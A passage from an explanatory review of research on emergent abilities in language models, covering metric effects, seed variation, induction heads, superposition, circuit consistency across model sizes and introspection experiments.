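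On eight of the datasets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the maths word problems of GSM8K in English and in Chinese. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and at most 500 billion training tokens, stayed close to chance on all four. The improvement started suddenly, but scores climbed gradually as the loss fell below 2.2.

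The bend remained when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy on the two exams with the probability of the right option. The Brier score improved before the loss reached 2.2, but they argue this was not progress on the task. On a question with four options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% has 0.75. Neither model has learned anything about the questions, so an improvement only counts as progress once the score falls below 0.75.

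Du and colleagues think the same mistake affects the LaMDA result. They suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the Brier score by the number of options, because the published values would otherwise be too low. If they are right, guessing would score between 0.16 and 0.25 on the four tasks shown, and only the largest LaMDA model did better. Snell and colleagues also found a bend under a probability-based metric, on MMLU and CommonsenseQA.

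The results suggest that the metric explains the jumps in arithmetic well but the jumps on exams poorly. The probability of a correct digit can rise long before the model gets whole sums right, but on MMLU even the probability of the right option stays flat for a long time.

The size at which a model reaches a loss threshold depends on how much data it is trained on, because more data also lowers the loss. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, a model trained on 300 billion tokens would need about 2.8 billion parameters to reach a loss of 2.2, and one trained on 1.4 trillion would need about 1.5 billion. These sizes are only illustrative, because loss also depends on the tokenizer and the training text, so a loss of 2.2 in Du and colleagues' experiments is not equivalent to 2.2 in Chinchilla's.

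### Models of the same size that succeed or fail by chance

Nearly all of the evidence so far comes from comparing one model of each size. But training also depends on a random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025, revised 2026), Zhao, Qin and colleagues found that the seed can determine whether a model learns a task at all.

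Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 random seeds for each size. At many sizes, the models split into those that could handle the longer numbers and those that mostly could not, with few in between. As size increased, the most common score jumped from low to high, but the share of models with an accuracy above 20% rose gradually over most of the range. The split remained when they used a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer. So each model really had either learned the method or failed to learn it, and the chance of learning it changed gradually with size.

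Variation between training runs can make a single series of models misleading. Suppose 20% of training runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next. If a developer trains one model of each size, there is a 48% chance that the smaller one fails and the larger one succeeds, which looks like a threshold.

To avoid the expense of repeatedly training language models from scratch, Zhao and colleagues took two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, replaced the last attention layer and the unembedding matrix with random numbers, and trained them further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. They made 80 versions of each model. With 10% MMLU questions in the mix, the versions with 0.5 billion parameters split into a group with scores near 0% and a group with scores of at least 25%. The versions with 1.5 billion parameters all scored around 25% or higher. The smaller versions also split when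 measured by loss, and a statistical test indicated that they were very unlikely to form a single group (p < 0.001).

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. A score near zero means the model fails to give a valid answer. The split therefore depends mostly on whether a model has relearned to answer in the required format, and less on its knowledge or reasoning.

In a third experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted two rules, the correct one based on sentence structure and a simpler one based on word order. The models were then tested on sentences for which the two rules give different questions. Most models with six layers scored 100% and some scored 0%, while models with three layers clustered around 70%, following neither rule consistently.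 Each six-layer model was therefore more consistent than the three-layer models, but the six-layer models differed more from one another.

Random success may also explain some of the U-shaped curves in the previous section. On a counting task, the average score fell over part of the range of sizes, while the average score among successful models kept rising. But the models tested were all small or partly retrained, so the results make it plausible that luck contributed to the jumps in GPT-3 or PaLM but don't show that it did.

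### Prompt examples, instructions and answer formats

Besides the ability it is named for, a few-shot test measures how well a model can use the examples in its prompt to work out what the task is and how to write the answer. According to Krakauer and colleagues' summary, Lu and colleagues argue that this skill, called *in-context learning*, accounts for much of the apparent emergence. They say it improves predictably with model size, and that instruction tuning makes models better at following directions. Scores on many unrelated tasks could then rise at similar sizes because they all depend on in-context learning.

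Two of the other results fit this view. The low-scoring Qwen models failed because of the answer format, and Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning helped only their larger models. In both cases, models that scored near chance might have had knowledge they could not yet use in the test.

However, Du and colleagues' data suggest that the format doesn't fully explain why MMLU scores start improving late. RACE, a reading test, also consists of multiple-choice exam questions with solved examples in the prompt, but scores on it improved from the start, while the same models were still guessing on MMLU. The models had evidently learned enough about the format to improve on RACE. Du and colleagues think MMLU is harder because it requires knowledge from school, university and professional courses, while RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer.

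In-context learning also needs to be explained, and one possible explanation is that it comes from particular attention patterns. If those patterns form suddenly, then explaining other jumps by in-context learning does not show that the jumps are gradual.

### The objection to the word "emergence"

Wei and colleagues took the idea of emergence from the physicist Philip Anderson, whose 1972 essay "More Is Different" argued that large systems need laws of their own. Krakauer and colleagues, who work in complexity science and neuroscience, object that most research on language models has dropped the main part of that idea. They report that *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey of around 100 papers, found that most of those papers equate emergence with a discontinuous improvement in scores.

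In complexity science, a property is emergent if it allows a simpler description of a system that still predicts what the system will do. For example, an engineer can predict a fluid's flow from quantities such as mass and pressure without tracking individual molecules. By this definition, a property can emerge gradually, and a sudden jump in a test score is not enough to establish emergence.

Krakauer and colleagues would accept a claim of emergence in a language model if researchers found a new, compressed representation inside the network and showed that the ability depends on it. They also distinguish emergent abilities from emergent intelligence. A calculator has many efficient methods for particular problems but cannot adapt any of them to a new kind of problem. Krakauer and colleagues see no proof yet that language models do better.

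The measurements are the same whatever the jumps are called, so the objection matters more for what researchers should look for. Two models could have the same curve of scores even if one replaced a collection of shortcuts with a general method and the other got slightly better at every step. Only examining the models' internals could distinguish these cases.

### Abruptness, predictability and size

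Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether the change is abrupt, whether anyone could have predicted it, and whether size caused it. The answers can differ even for a single task. For example, GPT-3's accuracy on addition rose abruptly, but the formula above predicts it reasonably well.

Whether an ability seems to appear suddenly depends on what one measures. The share of exactly correct answers can jump with size while the probability of each correct token rises smoothly. Likewise, with only one training run per size, success can appear suddenly even if the chance that a run succeeds rises slowly. The bend in MMLU scores is harder to remove by changing the metric, since it also appears in the probability of the right option. A claim that an ability "appears suddenly" should therefore come with the metric, the sizes tested and the number of training runs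 per size.

**Is it predictable?** Forecasting is hardest when every existing model is still guessing, because there is no trend to extend. The item-response method in the previous section has the same problem. Snell and colleagues found a partial solution, which is to fine-tune the existing models on the task. They describe a score by

chance level + slope × max(L* − L, 0),

where L is the pretraining loss and L* is the loss at which the score starts to rise. Fine-tuning raises L*, so weaker models begin to do better than chance, and more fine-tuning examples raise it further. They fitted a curve to this shift,

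L*(n) = k(log n)^α + C,

where n is the number of fine-tuning examples. They then extended the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt, which gives the loss at which a model should manage the task without fine-tuning. The small subsets of examples, often a few hundred, are the most useful for this because they are closest to the case being predicted.

The method came within 0.1 of the true threshold on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement. By the Chinchilla formula with 1.4 trillion training tokens, an error of 0.1 is the difference between a model with 3 billion parameters and one with about 14 billion, though many of the errors were much smaller. In the best cases, the method worked from models with a quarter of the training compute needed to reach the threshold, but some gaps between real models are larger than that. PaLM with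 540 billion parameters used more than eight times the training compute of PaLM with 62 billion, and Word in Context was one of the tasks on which the larger model jumped ahead.

Fine-tuning also requires examples of the task, so it can help a developer monitor a known danger, such as writing malicious software, but it gives no warning of an ability that nobody has thought to test.

Size is usually only one of several causes. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons, but could not test them separately because of the cost. Instruction tuning, which had seemed to need 68 billion parameters, soon worked in an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design. Du and colleagues note that Meta's LLaMA,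 with 13 billion parameters, does better than GPT-3 on MMLU because it was trained on more tokens and better-filtered data. Wei and colleagues also warn that the size at which an ability first appears is not fixed.

A model can still be too small to learn a task. In Zhao and colleagues' addition experiment, models with one layer never learned to handle longer numbers, however wide they were. Successful runs first appeared at three layers, but success did not become typical until the models were considerably larger. The smallest size that can learn a task may therefore be well below the size at which researchers first notice the ability, especially if they train only one model of each size.

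## What changes inside a model when it gains an ability?

Researchers can look for the cause of a new ability inside a model by comparing either *checkpoints*, which are copies of one model saved at different points in its training, or finished models of different sizes. Most of the evidence comes from checkpoints, which are easier to compare because the network keeps the same layers and heads throughout. But an account of how one model gains an ability during training may not explain why larger models have abilities that smaller ones lack.

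### Induction heads

The best-studied change during training is the formation of *induction heads*, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed through the training of 34 transformers. An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely as the next token. This takes two attention heads in different layers:

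1. A *previous-token head* in an earlier layer attends, at every token, to the token just before it and copies information about that token into the residual stream. The stream at "sat" now contains the information that the preceding token was "cat".
2. The induction head, in a later layer, acts at the second "cat". Its query matches the keys of tokens that came after an earlier "cat", so it attends to "sat", copies it and raises its logit.

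An induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer, so a model with one layer cannot have one. The same two heads work for any pair of tokens, so Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by showing the model a random sequence of tokens twice. The model could not have learned such a sequence from its training data, so a head that helps to predict the second copy must be using the first.

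To measure in-context learning as a whole, the team subtracted the loss at the 500th token of a text from the loss at the 50th, which shows how much the extra context helps. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, reports that this difference is under 0.15 before induction heads form and about 0.4 afterwards. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Nearly all of this gain comes between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and it causes a visible bump in an otherwise smooth loss curve. Some predictions get worse, because a model with induction heads is more likely to repeat the word that came next the first time, even when a different word follows the second time.

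The bump does not coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* reports the same bump in small models trained on another dataset. When the team changed the architecture in a way that made induction heads form at a different point in training, the gain in in-context learning moved to that point too. In small models without MLPs, they also removed individual heads and found that most in-context learning depended on the induction heads. They call their evidence for large models mainly correlational, because something else that changes in the same period could cause part of the gain.

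*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) shows a similar change in small transformers trained on a task that requires finding the right label in the prompt. The loss dropped suddenly to almost zero as induction heads formed in the second layer. After the drop, cutting the direct path from the first layer's heads to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. The same cut had hurt performance more earlier in training, so the model had first used a cruder method and later stopped depending on it.

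By Olsson and colleagues' measure, models of different sizes gain about the same amount from induction heads, at about the same point in training. The heads therefore explain little of the difference between small and large models, except for models with a single layer. Few-shot tests measure a narrower ability, which can still improve with size. Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads in larger models match tokens by meaning as well as by identity. Such a head could translate a sentence by attending to the corresponding word in the other language. They show heads that behave this way but have not worked out how the heads do it.

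### Moving attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two comparisons by following models of several sizes through training. It uses models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters from Pythia, an open family by the research group EleutherAI. Each size has ten training runs with different random seeds, and each run has 154 checkpoints.

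Each test is a single prompt. One prompt gives a string of digits and then repeats it without the last digit, and the model has the ability if it ranks the missing digit first. To find when the ability appeared, the team tested a checkpoint halfway through training, then one halfway through the remaining interval, and so on. This takes about eight tests instead of 154. The method works only if a model never loses the ability after gaining it, which the team confirmed in practice.

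All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned to complete the repeated string, but some models at the smaller sizes never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. Zhao and colleagues had found that the seed can determine whether a finished model has an ability, and in these runs it also affected when the ability appeared.

In a typical run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. For most of training, checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens (0.7% of the run). Probability is continuous, so an all-or-nothing metric cannot explain the jump. But the jump happened over training time on one prompt, so average scores could still improve smoothly with model size.

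Baherwani and colleagues then looked for the cause of the jump by patching. They took the last checkpoint without the ability and the first one with it, and gave both the same prompt. In the earlier checkpoint, they replaced one head's attention weights with those from the later one, without changing any parameters. They repeated this for every head and ranked the heads by how much the patch raised the probability of the correct token. Then they patched as many as 16 of the top-ranked heads together.

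Patching these heads recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. The team reports the recovery as curves rather than a single percentage. Patching more heads recovered more, so no single head was responsible. In the repetition task, one head attends to the previous token and another to the token to be copied, much like the pair Olsson and colleagues describe. On the sentence about Mary and John, a head that had put much of its weight on "John" moved most of it to "Mary".

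The result implies that the earlier checkpoint could already do much of the rest of the computation, since its later layers produced the right answer once its heads attended to the right tokens. Baherwani and colleagues conclude that learning where to attend is the bottleneck. The experiment supports this better for the jump itself than for training as a whole, because the MLPs and copying matrices had also been learning before the jump, and the checkpoint already included their progress.

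The team chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to measure the recovery, so another prompt might have given different heads. They checked this for repetition in seven of the models with 410 million parameters. On average, two prompts shared 6 of their 16 heads, compared with the one or two expected by chance. The overlap ranged from 2 heads in one model to 10 in another. The team had used single prompts because the ability appeared at different times for different prompts, so a model apparently does not learn to repeat strings in general at one moment.

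All the models have fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks are much simpler than an exam such as MMLU. The experiments therefore don't show whether new attention patterns also cause the late improvement that Du and colleagues observed on exams.

### Why the right attention pattern is hard to learn

In ordinary text, nobody knows which attention pattern a model should learn, so Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial tasks with a known best pattern. One task presents 16 random bits followed by 16 output bits. Each output bit indicates whether the number of ones among three particular input bits is odd or even, and the model has to discover which three. The loss stayed level for long periods and dropped in steps, one each time the model learned the right bits for another output. When the researchers added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct bits,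 the steps disappeared and the model learned the task almost at once.

They then varied the number of relevant bits. With 8 input bits, the models could learn any version of the task. With 32, they learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each output depended on a single bit or on all 32. The number of possible patterns probably contributes to this difficulty. There are 560 ways to choose 3 bits out of 16 and 12,870 ways to choose 8, but about 601 million ways to choose 16 out of 32.

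A second task used *cellular automata*, rows of cells in which each cell's next value depends on its own value and its two neighbours'. The pattern to learn is simple, but models took much longer to start improving when the rows were longer. With 512 cells, no model improved in 10,000 training steps. With the bonus to the correct attention scores, models started improving after about 100 steps, regardless of row length.

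These experiments may also explain why larger models learn sooner. Models with more attention heads reached a lower final loss on both tasks, and Baherwani and colleagues suggest that training searches for a useful pattern separately in each head. If each head had an independent 5% chance of learning the pattern, a model with 8 heads would succeed 34% of the time, one with 16 heads 56% and one with 32 heads 81%. Real heads are unlikely to be independent, but a gradual rise like this fits the seed experiments of Zhao and colleagues.

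Not every increase in size helped. On the task with random bits, a model with one layer did best, and models with 8 or 12 layers could not solve it in 10,000 steps. More layers did help on the harder cellular automata. MLP-Mixer, a design that mixes positions with a learned matrix instead of attention, learned the first task about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on the second. Unlike in induction, the right pattern in both tasks depends on the positions of the tokens and not on what they are.

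### How many small jumps can make a smooth curve

If models learn abilities in jumps, their average loss might be expected to fall in jumps too. The *quantization model*, which Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explains how it can fall smoothly. It assumes that a model's knowledge consists of many separate skills or facts, which the team calls *quanta*. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. The frequencies follow a power law, so that the k-th most useful quantum matters for a share of tokens

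p_k ∝ k^−(α+1).

In the simplest version, each token depends on one quantum. The loss on that token is b if the model lacks the quantum and a if it has it. A model with the first n quanta then has an average loss of

L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …),

and the part above a falls approximately as n^−α. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the loss follows a power law in model size.

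For example, let b be 3, a be 1 and α be 0.35, close to the corrected Chinchilla exponent:

| Quanta learned (n) | Average loss | Fall in average loss from the n-th quantum alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.725 | 0.026 |
| 100 | 1.329 | 0.0012 |
| 1,000 | 1.147 | 0.00005 |
| 10,000 | 1.066 | 0.000002 |

Learning the 1,000th quantum suddenly cuts the loss from 3 to 1 on the tokens that depend on it. But only about one token in 39,000 does, so the average loss hardly changes. Each tenfold increase in the number of quanta lowers the average loss by a little less than half as much as the previous tenfold increase, as in the Chinchilla formula.

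Michaud and colleagues trained small neural networks on 500 versions of a parity task, some much more common than others. Networks below a certain size failed at a given version and larger ones solved it, while the average loss followed a power law. The same pattern appeared over training time. Because the researchers built the data to consist of separate skills, the experiment shows only that abrupt gains in separate skills can produce a smooth average loss.

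For language, the team compared fully trained Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters, recording each model's loss on about 10 million individual tokens. The loss dropped sharply at one size for some tokens, but improved at several sizes for most. The quantization model can explain this if most tokens depend on many quanta, but that assumption would fit almost any gradual curve. The sharp drops are also uncertain because there was only one training run per size. The team acknowledges both problems and says its riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

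They also tried to find the quanta. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped together those that would change the model's parameters in similar ways during training. Some groups were recognisable skills, such as continuing a numbered list. Baherwani and colleagues later found that Pythia models abruptly learn to continue a pattern of this kind. If the groups are quanta, their sizes should fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of −1.08, given how the Pythia models' average loss fell with model size. The measured exponent was −1.24, but the uncertainty was at least 0.2, so the agreement is weak evidence.

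The quantization model does less well at relating size to data. It predicts that the loss falls with the amount of data with an exponent of α/(α + 1), which is 0.26 for an α of 0.35, while the corrected Chinchilla fit gives 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also finds that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps. The paper offers an alternative, the Domino model, in which the exponents for size and training steps are equal. The Domino model agrees better with published results, but the paper does not claim that it fully describes scaling.

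### Superposition and the benefit of width

In the quantization model, a small language model lacks the rarer skills. A small model might instead represent nearly everything a large one does, but less clearly. This would depend on superposition, in which a model packs more features into its residual stream than the stream has dimensions.

The smallest case has two features in one dimension, where feature A pushes an activation up and feature B pushes it down. A linear readout of A also picks up B, and it leaves at least half of A's variation unexplained (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*). A readout that ignores negative values gets A exactly right unless both features are active at once. If each is active on 1% of tokens independently, that happens on one token in 10,000. The errors that overlapping features cause in each other's readouts are called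 *interference*. A model can tolerate interference when features are rare, as most concepts are in most texts.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that much of the benefit of size comes from reduced interference between features. They trained small networks to compress many features into m dimensions and then recover them. By adjusting the training, they produced two kinds of solution. Under *weak superposition*, the network stored the most frequent features without overlap and ignored the rest. Its loss was the total frequency of the ignored features, as in the quantization model, and followed a power law only if the frequencies did. Under *strong superposition*, the network stored every feature, and the loss came from overlaps between them. This loss fell roughly as 1/m for many frequency distributions.

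The 1/m comes from geometry. If ν directions of length 1 share m dimensions, the largest overlap between any two of them, measured by their dot product, is at least

√((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))).

When ν is much larger than m, this is close to √(1/m). Squared errors depend on the squared overlap, which is close to 1/m. For the 50,257 tokens of GPT-2's vocabulary in 768 dimensions, the largest squared overlap is at least 0.00128. Doubling the width reduces this minimum to 0.00063, so wider models have less interference even if they represent the same features.

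To test this on real models, Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and its row of the unembedding matrix as the feature's direction. They compared trained models from four families, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between directions fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. The part of the loss that depends on size fell as m^(−0.91 ± 0.04). In the Chinchilla models, the number of parameters N grows as about m^2.52, so the corrected exponent for parameters gives an exponent of 0.88 for width. Halving this part of the loss therefore takes somewhat more than twice the width, and in the Chinchilla models even doubling the width means about 5.7 times as many parameters.

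Under weak superposition, models would store only the most frequent tokens. Because token frequencies follow a power law with an exponent close to 1, the loss would then fall very slowly with width. The measured loss falls faster, which is a good reason to think that language models store their vocabulary in strong superposition. It is weaker evidence about skills such as adding numbers, which involve the layers between input and output.

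The toy networks have no transformer layers. Liu and colleagues argue that developers choose width and depth together, so the loss from having too few layers should shrink at a similar rate to the loss from interference. If so, even when the total loss falls as 1/m, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from width. Their account also leaves out the effect of more data. They expect depth to matter more in future, because models between 70 and 700 billion parameters seem to have grown mainly by adding layers.

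The quantization model and strong superposition can both be partly right. A larger model may have less interference among the features it shares with a smaller one, and may also have attention patterns that the smaller one never learned. Loss curves alone are poor evidence for choosing between the two accounts, since both predict smooth curves.

### Features that appear and disappear during training

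Features are harder to follow than attention patterns, because the features in a dictionary trained on one checkpoint have no fixed match in a dictionary trained on another. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) solve this problem with a *crosscoder*, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that describes the activations of several checkpoints with one shared list of features. They applied it to the middle layer of three open models with about a billion parameters each, Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B.

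The team studied subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after a plural noun. Pythia-1B's accuracy rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. For each feature, they estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would weaken at each checkpoint without it. They then expressed the effects as shares that add up to about 1:

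| What the feature responds to in Pythia-1B | Share at 1 billion tokens | At 4 billion | At 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| "Man", usually as a singular noun | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Bayazit and colleagues interpret this as a shift from word fragments to more abstract grammatical categories. In the multilingual BLOOM-1B, more general features also replaced language-specific ones. The row for "man" does not fit a simple progression. The model may have stopped using the feature and then started again, or another feature may have served the same function at 4 billion tokens.

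Researchers described each feature after looking at the texts that activated it most, so the descriptions are partly a matter of judgement. The crosscoder also copies the activations imperfectly. Replacing the real activations with its copy raised the loss by up to about 0.2 in most cases. By the Chinchilla formula, that is roughly the difference in loss between a model with 1 billion parameters and one with 10 billion, so the copy may well miss features that matter.

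A model's internals can also change while its score stays the same. OLMo-1B's accuracy on the agreement test was nearly level after 33 billion tokens, but its activations kept shifting until training ended at 3 trillion. Kendiukhov describes something similar when a trained model learns new facts from additional data. The model first forms a rough, unstable circuit for a new fact, then makes the circuit more efficient while keeping its basic structure. Facts related to what the model has already learned fit into circuits more easily.

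*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) applies the mathematics of quanta to sparse autoencoders, which are tools for studying models from the inside. In the simplest case, as the autoencoder's dictionary grows, it picks up features in order from most to least frequent. A feature that seems to be missing from a model may therefore be present but too rare for a dictionary of that size to pick up.

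Bayazit and colleagues compared checkpoints from the same training run so that differences in tokenizer, training data or objective could not explain their findings. Comparing models of different sizes loses some of this control and requires matching features between residual streams of different widths. The plural-noun feature that matters in Pythia-1B at 4 billion tokens might appear later in a smaller Pythia model, or never, but their experiments did not test this.

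## Can small models stand in for large ones in research on internals?

If a model with 160 million parameters does a task the same way as one with a trillion, researchers can study the small one on a single graphics card. They then need to pay for work on large models only when studying small ones can't answer their question. But Wang and colleagues found their circuit for choosing "Mary" in GPT-2 small, and a chatbot thousands of times larger may not use the same one. Naseem lists whether circuits generalise from one model to another as a subject for future research, though a few direct comparisons already exist.

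### Circuits that recur across sizes

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, provide the best evidence that small models can stand in for large ones. They traced circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints throughout training on 300 billion tokens. The four tasks were indirect object identification, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, subject–verb agreement, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

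Patching every connection between components separately would have taken too long, so the team used gradients to estimate how much each one matters. They then looked for the smallest set of high-scoring connections that achieves at least 80% of the model's performance when the activations on all other connections are replaced with those from a sentence with a different answer.

Wang and colleagues' account of GPT-2 small largely held in Pythia. Tigges and colleagues tested the account by splitting it into steps and measuring how much each step depends on the heads that are supposed to perform it. For example, they measured the effect of cutting the S-inhibition heads' influence on the name movers, and divided it by the effect of cutting all the earlier heads' influence on the name movers. The ratios were generally above 50% in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For the heads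 that write the answer, they were above 70%.

Individual heads were less stable than the procedure. In the model with 160 million parameters, one head became a name mover after 4 billion training tokens and stopped being one after 30 billion. Other heads took over such roles, and the model's performance did not fall. This fits the finding by He and colleagues that the random seed affects which heads matter.

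The models also differed. The smallest Pythia model never learned the task with the two names. The second smallest has no heads that directly detect a repeated name, while the larger ones do. Some heads in GPT-2 small work against the right answer by suppressing words that have already appeared, but in Pythia the same kind of head helps, because it mainly suppresses the repeated name. Circuit size also grew with model size, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task, although the lower values mean little with so few sizes.

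Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can do, and all but the smallest model ended up doing them about equally well. The results suggest that when a small and a large model are equally good at something simple, they usually do it in a similar way. The team thinks it very possible that harder tasks, which allow a wider choice of methods, would show a different pattern. They also studied only one model family, Pythia, and computing costs kept them from tracing circuits in its 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models. The largest open-weight models have over 350 times as many parameters as the largest model they traced.

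### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

Nobody can find the mechanism of a behaviour in a model that doesn't have the behaviour. This is why Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied the full Chinchilla model with 70 billion parameters. They wanted to know how it answers MMLU questions, and compared it with two smaller models of the same family. They scored each model once on the letter it chose and once on which answer text it found most likely:

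| Parameters | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by answer text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model evidently has some of the knowledge, since it does better than chance on the answer text, but it can't turn that knowledge into a letter. To test this step alone, the team wrote questions that require no knowledge, such as which of four options corresponds to "concent", when one of them is "concent". Only the largest model did better than guessing. The smaller models' loss was ln 4, or 1.39, the same as if they had given each letter a probability of 25%. They had learned to answer with A, B, C or D, but their answers did not depend on which option was right. Patching in an activation from a question with a different answer would therefore have had no measurable effect.

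The large model has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, so it has 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs. Patching all 5,200 components one at a time would take 5,200 runs for each pair of questions. Lieberum and colleagues narrowed the search with *logit attribution*, which works because the final residual stream is a sum of everything the components have added to it. If the rescaling before the unembedding matrix stays fixed, each component's direct contribution to a logit is

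Δ = W_U f / RMS,

where f is what the component adds to the stream, W_U is the unembedding matrix and RMS is the rescaling factor. A single run gives this number for every component at once. The team subtracted the average over the four letters, to exclude components that merely make all the letters more likely.

The researchers averaged the results over 128 questions from six subjects on which Chinchilla does well. Just 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the total positive effect on the correct letter. The researchers then patched all 45 at once, replacing their activations with those from a question with a different correct letter, and the model mostly gave the other question's correct letter.

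The most informative of these components are the *correct letter heads*. At the final token, they attend to the letter of the correct option and copy it to the output. They depend on earlier heads that carry information from the text of the correct answer to the final token. One of these earlier heads, in layer 24, had a very large effect when patched but contributes little to the output directly, so attribution alone would not have revealed its importance.

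Other components follow cruder rules. Some heads mostly attend to one fixed letter whatever the answer is, and most of the 13 MLPs favour one or two letters. Lieberum and colleagues found no satisfying explanation for why the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller effects when patched. They also did not study how the model identifies the right answer, so they explain only the last part of the circuit.

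### What happened when the answer labels changed

A correct letter head compares a query at the final token with a key at each of the four letters. Lieberum and colleagues found that three dimensions were enough to represent these queries and keys without loss of performance. There, the keys form a tetrahedron with one letter at each corner, and the queries cluster in the direction of the right letter. They guessed that the corners stand for "first item in the list", "second item" and so on. If so, the heads should work just as well with other labels.

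They tested this by changing the questions and patching in attention computed from the three dimensions. Replacing the line breaks between options with full stops or semicolons made no significant difference, and neither did leaving out the introductory sentence. But when random capital letters such as O, E, B and P replaced A to D, the patch recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did poorly even without patching, and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing.

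The queries and keys for the new labels pointed in roughly the same directions as before, but they were closer to the average, which made the correct option stand out less. Lieberum and colleagues conclude that the heads use both the option's position in the list and the particular letter. This may be because lists labelled A, B, C, D are much more common in the training text than lists with random labels.

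The explanation doesn't seem to have failed because of Chinchilla's size. The algorithm Wang and colleagues proposed for GPT-2 small also failed to cover a modest change to the prompt, when Nainani and colleagues inserted "Mary was happy". A small model trained specifically on multiple-choice questions with random labels might well learn a cleaner rule than Chinchilla's, but that difference would make it a misleading stand-in.

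This behaviour may not always require 70 billion parameters. Lieberum and colleagues think it appeared only at that size because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, and that the task is not especially hard for a neural network. A smaller model trained on different data could therefore develop it too.

### Noticing a change in one's own activations

Some behaviours first attract attention in the most capable closed models. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can report changes a researcher makes to their activations. To get a vector for a word such as "dust", Lindsey took the activations for the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then added this vector to the residual stream while asking the model whether it detected an "injected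 thought". A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes before mentioning the word and then named it correctly.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the nine models tested, did best. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. None of the nine reported an injected thought in 100 trials where nothing was injected. The vectors also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, which rules out a simple bias towards yes. Among the other seven models, however, success was not strongly related to capability. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of these models, so the results can't show that the behaviour needs a certain number of parameters.

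Researchers have since found the behaviour in open-weight models small enough for detailed study. *Small Models Can Introspect, Too* (Vogel, 2025) describes a model with 32 billion parameters that at first seems unable to do the task. But the injection changes its logits, and a better prompt improves its answers considerably. A failed test may therefore mean only that the researcher used the wrong prompt, or counted answers when the effect was visible only in their probabilities.

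*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces a circuit in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. When the model is asked whether it detects an injected concept, a group of features in the later layers makes it answer no by default. If a researcher has injected a vector representing a concept, features in the layers just after the injection respond to it and suppress the first group, so the model can answer yes. Different concepts activate different early features, but these affect the same later ones. Naming the concept relies on mostly separate mechanisms in later layers.

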